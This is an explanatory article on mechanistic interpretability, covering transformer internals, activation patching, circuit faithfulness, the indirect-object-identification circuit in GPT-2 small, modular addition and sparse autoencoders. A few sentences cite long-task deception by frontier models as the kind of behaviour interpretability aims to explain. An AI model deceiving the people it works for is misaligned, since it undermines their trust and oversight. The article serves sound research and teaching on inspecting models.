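# Choosing what to interpret in a language model: behaviours, features, circuits and model size

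## What a behaviour, a feature and a circuit are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural research, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. A project in this field starts by choosing a *target*, which is the thing to explain, and a model in which to explain it. The target is usually a behaviour, a feature or a circuit. Understanding these terms requires a picture of what goes on inside a language model.

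### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a *logit*, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Software uses the logits to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a reply builds up one token at a time.

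In between, the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. The layers don't replace the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but whatever one layer adds is there for later layers to use. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

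stream after layer L = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can work out how much each contributor raised or lowered a given logit.

Two kinds of component in each layer add to the stream. *Attention heads* take information from the stream at one token and add it to the stream at a later one. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of hidden units, called *neurons*, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to them and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size.

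A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the multipliers it learns in training, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. Its *activations* are the values that a particular prompt produces in the residual stream, the heads and the neurons. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few million in research models to hundreds of billions or more in the largest commercial ones. The residual stream also widens with size, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

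### One example, three targets

Imagine a chat model that answers in the language of the question. To "Which animal barks?" it replies "dog", and to "Quel animal aboie ?" it replies "chien". (This is an imaginary model, and all the numbers for it are imaginary too.)

A *behaviour* is a regularity in a model's outputs that is measurable without looking inside the model. Here it is the rate at which replies match the language of the question, say 97 in 100. A researcher who studies a behaviour wants to know how often it occurs and whether it fails in cases such as two-word questions, questions in Occitan, or a French question about an English poem. The evidence is a large, varied set of questions and a way of scoring the replies. The rate doesn't show how the model chooses the language, since many different computations could produce the same rate. Still, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs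 Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns against dismissing behaviour as an inferior kind of evidence, because the pattern of failures narrows down the possible computations. If the imaginary model switches to English whenever a French question contains three English names, it is more likely counting the words in each language than going by the first word.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. The candidate here is "this text is in French", and we want to know whether and where a signal inside the model represents it. Barez and colleagues require that the signal predict the property and that it causally affect the related outputs. A signal that is strong on French text but has no effect on the model's output would fail the second requirement.

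Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes means the property and sometimes the thing inside the model that carries it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four carriers that are called features: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. In the example, French is the feature. Its carrier might be one neuron or a *direction*, which is a vector in the space of activations. If it is a direction, the signal for French gets stronger as the activations extend further along that vector.

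*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for a feature. One is to start from a concept and search for parts of the network that match it, which finds only what researchers thought to look for. The other is to break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. Researchers do this with *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. This second approach can reveal features nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to describe each part and test each description.

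A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the example, it is the path from the signal for French to the higher probability of "chien" than "dog". Perhaps one head moves the signal from "quel" and "aboie" to the end of the question, where a few hundred MLP neurons combine it with whatever represents barking animals. To show how the model gets from the signal to the answer, the evidence has to cover the parts on the path, the links between them and their joint effect. Some researchers look for the parts behind an ability across a whole dataset of prompts, such as all French questions, while others trace a single prompt.

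Success with one target doesn't guarantee success with the others. The model might match languages 97 times in 100 without any one signal for French, because French tokens make other French tokens more likely through thousands of small connections. Or a clear signal for French might exist but not affect the language of the reply. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one target or level of detail is right in general. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems, and which matters most depends on what the biologist is trying to find out.

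### Probes, steering, ablation and patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations at one layer for a thousand French sentences and a thousand others, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, which is why *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classes probing as a correlational method.

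The other techniques all interfere with the model. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the model's activations to change what it does. A simple way to make one is to subtract the average activations on English text from the average on French text. If adding the result makes the model answer an English question in French, the direction has a causal influence on the reply. But other directions may have the same effect, and this one may not capture all of how the model represents French.

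*Ablation* switches off a part of the model, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods are imprecise. The activations at one spot may encode the language of the text, the fact that it is a question and the topic of barking, and ablation removes all of them.

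*Activation patching* is more selective. It copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model process the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model stores the language.

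Both versions of the barking question end in a question mark. The model computes the first word of its reply at that token, so the researcher patches there. She runs the model on the French question and saves the output of one attention head at the question mark. She then runs it on the English question, replacing the same head's output at that token with the saved one. She measures the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "chien" minus the logit of "dog".

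| Run | "chien" | "dog" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French question | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| English question | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| English question, one head patched from the French run | 13 | 14 | −1 |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the effect of a patch as the change it makes to such a measure. Here the effect is −1 − (−6) = +5. The two unpatched runs are 10 apart, so copying this head's output closes half the gap. The model still outputs "dog", so a researcher who checked only the final word would have missed the head.

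That is one reason why both papers favour logit differences. Another is that the measure is unaffected by any part of the model that raises both words equally, such as one that merely makes animal names more likely. However, a patch that damages the model tends to lower the logit of the leading answer, which also shrinks the gap, so it helps to check the separate logits. In the table, the logit for "chien" rises by 4 and the logit for "dog" falls by 1, as expected from a real signal for French.

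The direction of copying also matters. The patch above tests whether French activations in this head are *sufficient* to restore the French answer. Copying English activations into the French run tests whether the French ones are *necessary*. Suppose that reverse patch lowers the difference only from +4 to +3. This can happen even if the first patch worked, because a second head may carry the same signal. Heimersheim and Nanda liken this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. With an AND gate, restoring only one of two missing inputs has no effect, but breaking either one turns the output off. Real models do contain backup heads that take over when something disrupts the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, which makes the main head look much less important than it is.

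### Faithfulness as a ratio

Patching one head at a time suggests which parts belong to a circuit. To test the whole proposal, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow earlier work in writing this *faithfulness* as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

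where m is a measure such as the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. The term m(model) is its value for the intact model, m(circuit) its value when only the circuit still works normally, and m(nothing) its value when every part is under ablation. Say the imaginary model averages +4 on French questions, the circuit alone gives +3, and with everything ablated the figure is −1. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

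The ratio can exceed 1, so a value of 0.8 shouldn't be read as "the circuit explains 80% of the behaviour". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of garden-path sentence, which are sentences whose opening invites a misreading. One circuit scored 0.20 and the other 3.48, so the second favoured one reading over the other about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. A circuit can score above 1 when it leaves out attention heads that consistently push the model away from the right answer.

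A high score also leaves open whether the intact model depends on the circuit, a point that *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presses. To find out, one has to ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the rest of the imaginary model still gives +2 on its own, the same formula yields 0.6, and most of the behaviour gets by without the circuit. (Arora and colleagues call this second figure *completeness*. Confusingly, a perfect circuit scores 0 on it.)

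Both numbers depend on how the researcher does the ablation, so a faithfulness of 0.8 in two papers may not be the same result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) divides the procedure into six choices, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to replace them with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and whether to do so at every token or only at some.

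### Superposition and the doubt about single neurons

Neurons are a convenient place to search for features because they come with the model and can be examined one by one, whereas finding a direction takes an extra tool such as a classifier or an SAE. Early work on image models found some neurons with a clear role, such as detecting curves. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to something that cats and cars share. Neurons like this are called *polysemantic*, and they make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible ones, which nobody can consider separately.

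Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in InceptionV1. One layer had a neuron that detected only cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers guessed that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

The *superposition* hypothesis generalises the guess to the claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU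 turns negative numbers into zero. One version had five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it began to store extra ones at oblique angles. This overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too. But sparse features are rarely active together, and a negative b lets the ReLU set those faint values to zero. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

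If large language models work the same way, each neuron contributes to many features, and the natural unit to interpret is a direction. This reasoning led much of the field to move from neurons to SAEs. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large models work this way, and Arora and colleagues have since found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from SAE units.

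### Small open models and frontier models

The second choice is the model, and there are reasons to pick a small one and reasons to pick a large one. Small open models take little compute to run, and anyone can download their weights and read or overwrite every activation. For *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used Pythia, a series of research models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differed only in their random seed, and Trott examined every version at 16 points in training, for a total of 576 snapshots. The whole analysis ran on a 2022 Mac laptop. Nobody trains a frontier model nine times to compare seeds. In 2021, when GPT-3 had 96 layers, Elhage and colleagues studied even smaller transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, because they thought the simplest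 models were the most fruitful place to begin.

Small models can't do much. A fairly small one can answer in the right language, but it can't carry out a deception over a long task. The behaviours that worry people appear in *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. Mueller and colleagues note that as models grew, they became more interesting to study but much harder to analyse. In a larger model, the relevant computation may be spread over many more parts. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, while a deception plays out over thousands.

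Companies usually keep the weights of their frontier models private, so an outsider can measure a behaviour but can't probe, patch or ablate anything. Choosing a frontier model therefore limits most researchers to studying behaviours. Mid-sized open models, such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Arora and colleagues used, are a common compromise.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

Researchers ask of any finding whether it generalises, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

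One worry is whether the result holds for other inputs to the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result is not evidence about prompts outside the distribution that produced it. The head that carried French in the barking question might do nothing in a two-page French letter, or in a Spanish question. This worry is manageable because the researcher has the model and can try more prompts.

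Whether a claim also holds in other models is a separate question, which testing more prompts on the same model can't answer. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and asks what would justify extending a claim from one instance to another. It isn't obvious which parts of a claim should carry over. "Head 3 in layer 5 carries French" can't transfer literally, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. What might transfer is that some head has this function, roughly how deep in the network it sits, when in training it appears, or which other parts it works with. A claim can transfer in one of these respects and not in another. In the Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps across sizes and seeds, but their position varied considerably more.

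Anyone who studies a small model to learn about a large one relies on this second kind of generalisation. Olah and colleagues called the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models *universality*, and acknowledged in 2020 that their evidence for it was anecdotal. They wrote that if universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

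## Case studies of one behaviour in one small model

One way to choose a target is to pick a behaviour narrow enough to describe in a sentence, then search a small model for the circuit that produces it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case, studies *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

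### The prompts and the measure

The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random first names, places and objects. Each inserted word was one token long, so a given role always fell at the same position within a template. The two names at the start of the sentence could appear in either order.

Their measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and "Mary" was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time. The average probability of "Mary" was only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with a word other than these two names. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on this task at only about 80%.

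Each prompt also had a matched version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer, but the grammar stays the same and a name still fits at the end. Swapping in an activation from the matched prompt therefore removes the information that identifies the right name and little else.

### Path patching

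Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. If the answer changes, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through a dozen later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to tell these apart. It tests the direct route from one sending head to one receiver, which can be a later head or the final output, and it takes four runs:

1. Run the three-name prompt and save all activations.
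2. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved value from run 2, except the sender, which gets its value from run 1. Record what would now arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Run 3 holds the other heads fixed, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them, though it can still pass through the MLPs. A large drop in the final measure means that this route carries something the answer depends on. The team averaged over at least 200 pairs of prompts for each route. They began with the final output as the receiver, found the heads that feed it, and made those heads the next receivers, working backwards through the model.

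### Working back from the answer

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to a name and copy it to the output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
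| Previous token | 2 | Record at that word that "John" came just before it, which the induction heads need |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are off |

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a strong direct effect on the logits. Three of them raised Mary's lead, and an average of 59% of their attention went to her name. The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed names directly through each head's weights and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

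That leaves the question of why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into the part of a name mover that determines where it looks turned up the four S-inhibition heads, which themselves attend mostly to the second "John". Their output turned out to contain two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. By reversing the signals separately, the team could estimate how much each contributes:

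logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as +1 when it is normal and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it belongs to an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, so the heads mainly pass along a pointer to a place in the sentence. The duplicate token and induction heads supply that pointer. The induction heads' role was a surprise, because researchers knew them for continuing a sequence that has occurred before.

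When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, called backup heads, had started doing the copying. The researchers suspected this was a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

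To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This percentage is a plain ratio and, unlike the formula in the previous section, doesn't subtract the fully ablated baseline. The team left the MLPs intact, and what they contribute remained an open question.

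Their test of *completeness* differs from Arora and colleagues' test. It removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the team removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads, removing some of them left the circuit's and model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern. The paper acknowledges that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test.

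*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. The researchers tested each head by looking for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the score. All 26 heads passed, although for some the change was only around 1% of the original score.

The team also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have chosen the smaller circuit. But it did clearly worse than the full circuit on completeness when heads were removed at random or by class.

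### Why this behaviour was a good target

The team's choice of behaviour made much of this possible. The answer is a single token, so one number captures the effect of any patch, and nobody has to follow a computation across a long reply. The matched prompts isolate the relevant information. The model also performs the task reliably by this measure. If it had given John the higher probability half the time, every average would have mixed prompts where the circuit worked with prompts where it didn't.

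The algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) is easy to guess: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers therefore knew what to look for. Once they had found attention heads that avoid the repeated name, it made sense to search for heads that detect the repetition. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives similar reasons for returning to IOI in 2026, including the single-token answer and the controlled templates, and adds that results can now be compared with an existing literature.

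### A network whose whole algorithm is known

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, got further with a much simpler network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. This is the network's only task, and there are only 12,769 possible inputs.

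The network turns each number into an angle. With a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, too close to 1 to separate the two answers clearly. The network adds the cosines for five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

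The team could check this account against almost everything in the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else lowered the error measure by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP that carry the sines and cosines of these five frequencies made the network do worse than random guessing.

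The result also explained *grokking*, in which networks like this one first memorise their training examples, and their accuracy on new ones jumps only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, the team saw the algorithm form gradually from around pass 1,400, long before the jump.

An IOI study this thorough is hard to imagine, because GPT-2 small does thousands of things besides IOI, and any of its heads may serve many of them. Even for arithmetic, an explanation of one network doesn't necessarily fit another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use another method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one more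 abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks do the same thing depends on how abstractly one describes them.

The guess also has to be expressed in the right mathematical terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that networks that learn modular *multiplication* use a clean algorithm, which converts the problem into addition. Their method had seemed messier and less interpretable because the analysis had used a mathematical transform suited to addition instead of the version for multiplication.

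### The IOI circuit on new prompts

The three-step algorithm for IOI implies that GPT-2 small should have trouble with prompts outside the original set in which both names occur twice, because dropping the repeated names leaves nobody. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then wrongly preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it preferred John only 0.4% of the time, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The circuit had led them to a real weakness, although they acknowledge that someone could have found it without knowing the circuit.

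But the model still predicted Mary over John in most cases, and the algorithm doesn't explain how. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that mention Mary two or three times and John twice before the final blank. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit rebuilt for these prompts |
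|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the full model on the new prompts, where it should have failed. On prompts that mention Mary three times, its faithfulness was 2.59. This result comes from how the circuit was tested. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate every connection outside it, and in the original circuit the duplicate token heads get their input only from the second "John". Information about a second "Mary" can't reach them, so the circuit can only flag John as the repeated name, which happens to give the right answer. In the full model, information about both repetitions reaches these heads.

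The team then looked for the circuit that the model uses on these prompts. It contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, and added only ten connections for each extra Mary. Its faithfulness was 0.77 for two Marys and 0.78 for three. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. One previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

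The same parts appeared in the circuit for the new prompts, and most heads kept their roles, but the simple summary of what they compute together no longer held. There are two reasons for caution about the overlap. First, the researchers started from the old circuit and added to it, which made finding it again more likely, although they also reran path patching across all the heads. Second, the overlap needs a baseline, because two circuits can share many parts even when their tasks have little in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks. This is less of a problem for the IOI circuit, which is made of attention heads.

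The same heads can also work in different ways within the original prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups according to which name came first. One name mover is important in both groups but receives very different signals in each. When "Mary" comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, that cue isn't available, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.) *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates, in IOI and two other tasks, a difference hidden by a single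 circuit averaged over all the templates.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Other tests have also produced misleading scores like the 2.59. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87%, using variations of the original procedure. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and ablating at every token lowered it. Some versions gave results above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which ablated single connections at specific tokens, had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a given sentence.

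Often no version is the correct one, because each suits a different question. Setting a head's output to zero removes all its information, including that a name should come next, so the circuit must contain whatever provides that information. Replacing the output with its average over the three-name prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. It is reasonable to want to explain either the whole prediction or only the choice between names.

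Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from another prompt can lead to different conclusions about what the neurons do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because their activations are nearly the same for every question. The model needs this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries information about any particular capital.

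### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Even a circuit with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

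They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two different algorithms for XOR and then looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the steps of each algorithm would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The problem worsened as the networks grew, and the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which may be a hopeful sign for language models, since they learn a great many tasks. The paper acknowledges that its networks are very unlike language models, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to go away with size should show why.

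Finding several circuits for one behaviour matters less if they are incomplete descriptions of the same algorithm than if they are different algorithms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found what looks like the first case in the Pythia models. They used a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to predict D. An automatic method extracted 75 circuits from prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in a way that suggested a separate mechanism for rare tokens, but connections found on one kind of prompt also helped on the others. A shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Running the method again on the same kind of prompt also gave different circuits, so many of the differences came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference,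 the team trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms.

Disjoint circuits also occur outside toy networks. Yavuz tried to make three small language models give the intermediate answer to a two-step question, such as "France" when the question asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Patching 12 neurons was enough in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two non-overlapping sets of neurons were each enough on their own, at least by the logit measure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that a task can have several faithful circuits that barely overlap.

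A published circuit is therefore best read as one possible circuit for its behaviour. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting the circuit several times and keeping the connections that recur in most runs, which at least filters out those that a single search found by chance.

### The objection that the targets are easy

IOI and modular addition are among the field's best results, but critics object to how researchers chose them. In a 2022 survey of interpretability research, Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and their co-authors criticised hand-picked examples and weak evaluation, and Casper later criticised the field's reliance on toy problems. If researchers choose behaviours because they are easy to explain, their successes are weak evidence that the methods work on behaviours that matter. The IOI study is open to this criticism because its task has obvious matched prompts and an algorithm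 that can be written in three lines beforehand. Researchers studying a long deception would have no obvious matched prompt and could not write out the algorithm so briefly in advance.

Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where research on fruit flies can reveal things that hold for other species. Backup heads are a fair example of a finding that carries over, since they complicate ablation in any model that has them. Researchers can also calibrate their methods on simple models whose circuits they already know. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used tiny transformers compiled from a written program, on which three automatic methods had seemed to make mistakes. The supposed right answers assumed one kind of ablation and the methods used another. Once the two matched, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

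This is a good argument for using easy targets to test methods, because a method that fails on a known circuit is certainly flawed. It gives less support for treating easy targets as evidence about harder ones, since a method may succeed because of the properties that made the case easy. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures were specific to one small network and one task.

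A famous case is also less useful as a test, because an AI agent asked to find the circuit may just remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

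## Feature dictionaries trained on small and large models

For the IOI study, the researchers needed a behaviour they could describe before they looked inside the model. Researchers can also start without a behaviour. They record a model's activations, train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break them into thousands or millions of parts, and look through the parts for something worth explaining. Sharkey and colleagues support this approach with the example of the modular addition network, whose use of sines and cosines researchers understood only in retrospect.

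The result is an inventory of *latents*, the units of the SAE. Many papers call them features, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two terms. A latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature the language model uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The *encoder* takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each latent i:

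fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The *decoder* has a fixed direction dᵢ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts w, b, d and c over millions or billions of activation vectors to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. This version assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

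Suppose the imaginary bilingual model from earlier has activations of only two numbers, and "chien" produces x = (3, 4). Suppose also that an SAE with three latents has encoder weights equal to its directions, with c = 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Latent | Direction | Bias | Strength on "chien" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | −3 | ReLU(3 − 3) = 0 |
| Animals | (0, 1) | −4 | ReLU(4 − 4) = 0 |
| French animal names | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | ReLU(5 − 1) = 4 |

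Only the third latent is active, so the rebuilt vector is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and the penalty is 0.4, for a loss of 1.4. If this were the only activation, training could raise the third bias until the strength reached 4.95, where the loss is just under 0.5. A strength of 5 would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the larger penalty would make the loss slightly higher.

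The SAE could also rebuild (3, 4) exactly with French at 3 and Animals at 4, but the penalty would be 0.7. Using one specialised latent gives a smaller penalty than using two general ones, which causes problems later.

Newer designs avoid the shrinkage. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a rule called *TopK*, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. McDougall and colleagues use *JumpReLU*, which leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. They penalise the number of active latents rather than their strengths. Using one latent in place of two still frees one of the k places under TopK and lowers the penalty under JumpReLU.

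### From a latent to a named feature

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, showed in detail how to label them. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, partly because a latent in its only MLP affects the logits almost directly. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, pursued the same idea at about the same time, also to address the problem of neurons with several meanings.

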